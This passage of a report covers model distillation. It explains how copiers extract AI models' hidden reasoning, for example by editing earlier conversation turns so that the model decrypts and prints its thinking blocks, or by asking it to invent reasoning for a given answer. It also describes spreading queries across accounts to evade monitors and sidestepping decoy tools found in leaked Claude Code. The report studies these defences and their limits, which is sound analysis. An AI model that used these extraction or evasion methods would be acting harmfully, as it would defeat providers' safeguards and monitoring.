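Detecting copying is harder still in real traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on a public log of chatbot conversations, and a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in about 12%. Ordinary users also act in groups, for example when a class gets the same homework or a company runs a script from several accounts. A copying campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive of these groups.

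This limits how often any detector based on queries alone can catch copiers. If a group of honest users that behaves exactly like the copiers appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, the detector can catch the copiers in at most α/π of weeks. With π at 10% and α at 1%, that is at most one week in ten. Teams testing a model on GSM8K from several accounts set off one of Khilar's detectors about as often as copiers did.

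Khilar's best detector looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. On weeks of data not used to design it, it caught simple campaigns every week and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But the copiers held at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When they held 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. Fifty copying accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Detection is easier for a provider that has already linked some of the accounts through payment or network records. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found almost all the others, though with thresholds that a real provider couldn't set in advance.

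Evading detection also makes copying less effective. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a student with 360 million parameters at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign gave. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the result comes from only that one student and one math benchmark.

The hardest case may be a service that resells access and passes along its own customers' requests. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of one that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. These requests come from real people, so they may not be enough on their own to distinguish the service from ordinary users. Khilar didn't test this case.

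Even when a detector catches a copier quickly, the copier has already collected some replies. Khilar's detectors usually caught the simplest campaign in its first week, after about 1,640 queries. Those replies were enough to raise the student's GSM8K score by 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9-point gain from 10,000 queries.

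## Which providers alter outputs against distillation, and what does that mean for customers?

The large American providers have published a good deal about hiding their models' reasoning and closing copiers' accounts, but much less about altering the replies (output perturbation).

Google has come closest to saying that it alters outputs against distillation. In a February 2026 threat report, its Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The group said Google's systems had recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, and that Google's real-time defenses can degrade the performance of student models. That might mean that Google alters the text, or only that students learn less when the reasoning is missing.

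The same month, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Researchers have struggled to do both at once. The announcement included no method or measurements. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, lists model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement as parts of the company's approach.

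### The Claude Code leak

The most specific evidence of altered content came from an accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, sends requests to a Claude model and carries out the actions the model chooses. On March 30, 2026, Anthropic published a version that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the leak exposed over 512,000 lines, and people had copied the package more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak didn't include the Claude model's weights.

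The code contained a setting named ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. The security company Trend Micro says it injects fake tool definitions to stop competitors from training on the traffic. A tool definition describes an action the model can request, such as reading a file. A student trained on that traffic might learn to call tools that don't exist.

But the leak covered only the software that customers run. It showed that Claude Code could attach a request for "fake_tools" to its messages, depending partly on a switch that Anthropic controlled remotely. It didn't show what Anthropic's servers did with that request. If the servers had added invented tools to the ordinary list, Claude would presumably have called one occasionally, and the customer would have seen an error. The servers may instead have put the decoys somewhere less prominent, perhaps with an instruction not to use them.

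It is also unclear how the decoys would reach a copier. Someone who records the traffic on their own computer sees what the program sent and what came back. A tool that the server adds after receiving the request appears in that record only if it changes Claude's reply, which would make it output perturbation. Otherwise, the decoys would mislead only a copier who got Claude to recite its hidden instructions.

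A second mechanism in the code covered the text Claude writes between tool calls, such as an explanation of the edit it is about to make. The server would return a summary instead of this text, so someone training a copy on the outputs would get only the summaries. It would also send a coded signature that let it restore the original text on the next turn. In the leaked version, this worked only for Anthropic employees, so it isn't evidence that customers were getting summaries of this text in March.

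The fake tools would have been easy to avoid. A copier could delete the request from outgoing messages, turn the feature off with one setting, or reach Claude through another cloud company, where the program never made the request.

*Inside Claude Code* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed a packaging mistake. So the files were genuine, but that doesn't establish that any customer's session ever contained a fake tool. The effect on students is also unknown. Measuring it would require training one student on traffic with the feature on and another with it off, then comparing how often each calls nonexistent tools and how many programming tasks each completes.

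### How providers keep the reasoning hidden

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's program can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can pick up its earlier reasoning. This left a gap because Claude could read the block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* help article explains that a customer could edit the conversation before the block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. For example, someone trying to copy Claude might ask for a proof, then go back and change the opening instructions to require Claude to repeat all its earlier reasoning.

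OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes operators who had been making similar attempts since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning. They manipulated their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations.

When a developer sends a thinking block back to Anthropic's API, the API now checks that the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and all the messages before the block are unchanged. If any of them differ, the API returns an error or removes the block, depending on the developer's setting. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

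A further check limits which models can read a block. For example, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning that Claude Fable 5.1 produced. A copier therefore can't give the stronger model's reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards and ask that model to reveal it. On the newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for a copier to continue from a new account after a ban, and protects an honest customer whose transcript leaks.

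*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes similar changes at OpenAI. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it. Classifiers also scan the details of each tool call, because a model could otherwise write its reasoning into a request to an outside program. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A machine-written news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the success rate for extraction from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models.

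These tests measure how often reasoning leaks. OpenAI also tested how much the reasoning helps a student. In coding and defensive security work, students trained on the exact traces did better than those trained only on high-level summaries, even after light RL. On math problems, Javaheri and colleagues had found almost no difference between summaries and full traces after RL. The amount of RL or the subject may explain the disagreement. If OpenAI's result holds up, hiding the exact reasoning hinders copiers somewhat in the areas where providers worry most about misuse.

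### The 90 to 99% fall at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now 10 to 100 times lower, which is the same as a 90 to 99% reduction, so the "data" is reasoning. These safeguards withhold reasoning and don't perturb outputs, so the result is no evidence for or against methods that alter a model's probabilities or rewrite its traces.

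The figure also includes only the extraction that Anthropic detects, so it would show a decline even if copiers had just switched to a less visible method. A copier who can't see the reasoning still receives Claude's answers, code and tool calls.

Some copiers have also worked around hidden reasoning by asking the model to write a substitute. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. The resulting trace may still teach a student well, even though it isn't the one Claude originally used. Checking for edited conversations doesn't prevent this, because the copier hasn't edited anything. Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect such prompts. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which supplies a reward for RL without a reasoning trace.

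### What these measures cost honest customers

Many ordinary programs edit earlier parts of a conversation to shorten old messages, update the date in the standing instructions, or add a tool halfway through. On affected accounts, such a program now gets an error unless its developer rewrites it or chooses to have Claude's earlier reasoning removed. Removing the reasoning lets the conversation continue, but Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Anthropic offers replacement features for the common cases and says unchanged conversations are cheaper to process because the API can reuse more of its earlier work.

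The problem can be hard for a developer to spot. On models that check only new accounts, a developer with an older account may see no errors while customers with newer accounts do. A program that switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to a cheaper model partway through a conversation also loses the stronger model's reasoning for the turns the cheaper model handles. The API reports this loss only if the developer requests it with a special header. But Anthropic documents the behavior and doesn't charge for the removed blocks, and the reasoning becomes readable again if the conversation returns to the stronger model.

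The more basic complaint is that customers can't see why a model acted as it did. For *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) looked for the reasoning in Claude Code's session records and found a 600-character signature but no text. The program can display what it calls extended thinking, but this is a summary, a fact he found Anthropic's documentation "awfully indirect" about. He warned developers not to promise anyone an audit trail. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. He concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a customer may not notice until the agent has done damage.

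Customers still have some oversight because they can record which files an agent changed and which commands it ran. But this record may not show a destructive command until the agent has issued it. A summary might give an earlier warning if it keeps the relevant detail, though customers can't check whether it does.

### Blocked accounts

According to DoNews, OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that these networks replace each banned account with a new one. The number of bans is therefore not a measure of how much copying continues. Anthropic also tightened identity checks for the education, security research and startup programs that copiers had exploited, so honest applicants face more paperwork.

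### The advice from US agencies

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions. Providers should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach maximum usage or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They should compare their findings with other model companies, cloud platforms and resellers. They should also "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillation attempts to make copying less worthwhile.

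The advisory also describes copiers who would be hard to fool this way, because they use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures and their systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Such a copier could send the same set of questions with known answers through all its accounts and drop any account that scored worse than the others. Altering the replies would then have much the same effect as a ban, except that the copier might take longer to notice.

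A provider could try to evade a copier's checks by degrading only answers that are hard to score, such as explanations, legal arguments or essays. But honest customers flagged by mistake would have just as much trouble checking those answers, so these are the alterations they would be least likely to notice.

### Does a provider have to tell its customers?

The practical argument for secrecy is that a notice on each altered reply would let the copier identify and discard those replies. The agencies' word "subtly" implies that the recipient shouldn't notice the changes.

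A provider can announce that it alters some replies without marking which ones. This would tell copiers little they don't already know, because the US government has publicly recommended the practice and copiers are already testing for it. Customers would gain more than copiers would. A hospital or a bank could ask for a written guarantee that its account was exempt, and a customer who noticed a sudden drop in quality would know to ask whether altered replies were the cause. Anthropic discloses its edited-conversation check in roughly this way, in documentation that copiers can also read.

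Contracts don't settle whether a provider may deliberately make its replies worse. Anthropic says its usage policy and terms of service prohibit illicit distillation. A ban like that gives a provider grounds to close the account of a customer who breaks it, but much weaker grounds to keep charging that customer for worsened replies, and no grounds to charge a customer who has done nothing wrong for them. A provider could explicitly reserve the right to worsen replies in its terms, but customers could then learn that it might do so.

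Consumer law is more likely to help individual subscribers than companies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test treats a false statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Most people would probably care whether a paid service sometimes gives deliberately worse answers. EU law requires digital services sold to consumers to match their description and be of the quality consumers can reasonably expect. A provider could answer that it advertises no fixed level of accuracy and that its models make mistakes anyway, but that defense is less convincing when it introduced the errors on purpose.
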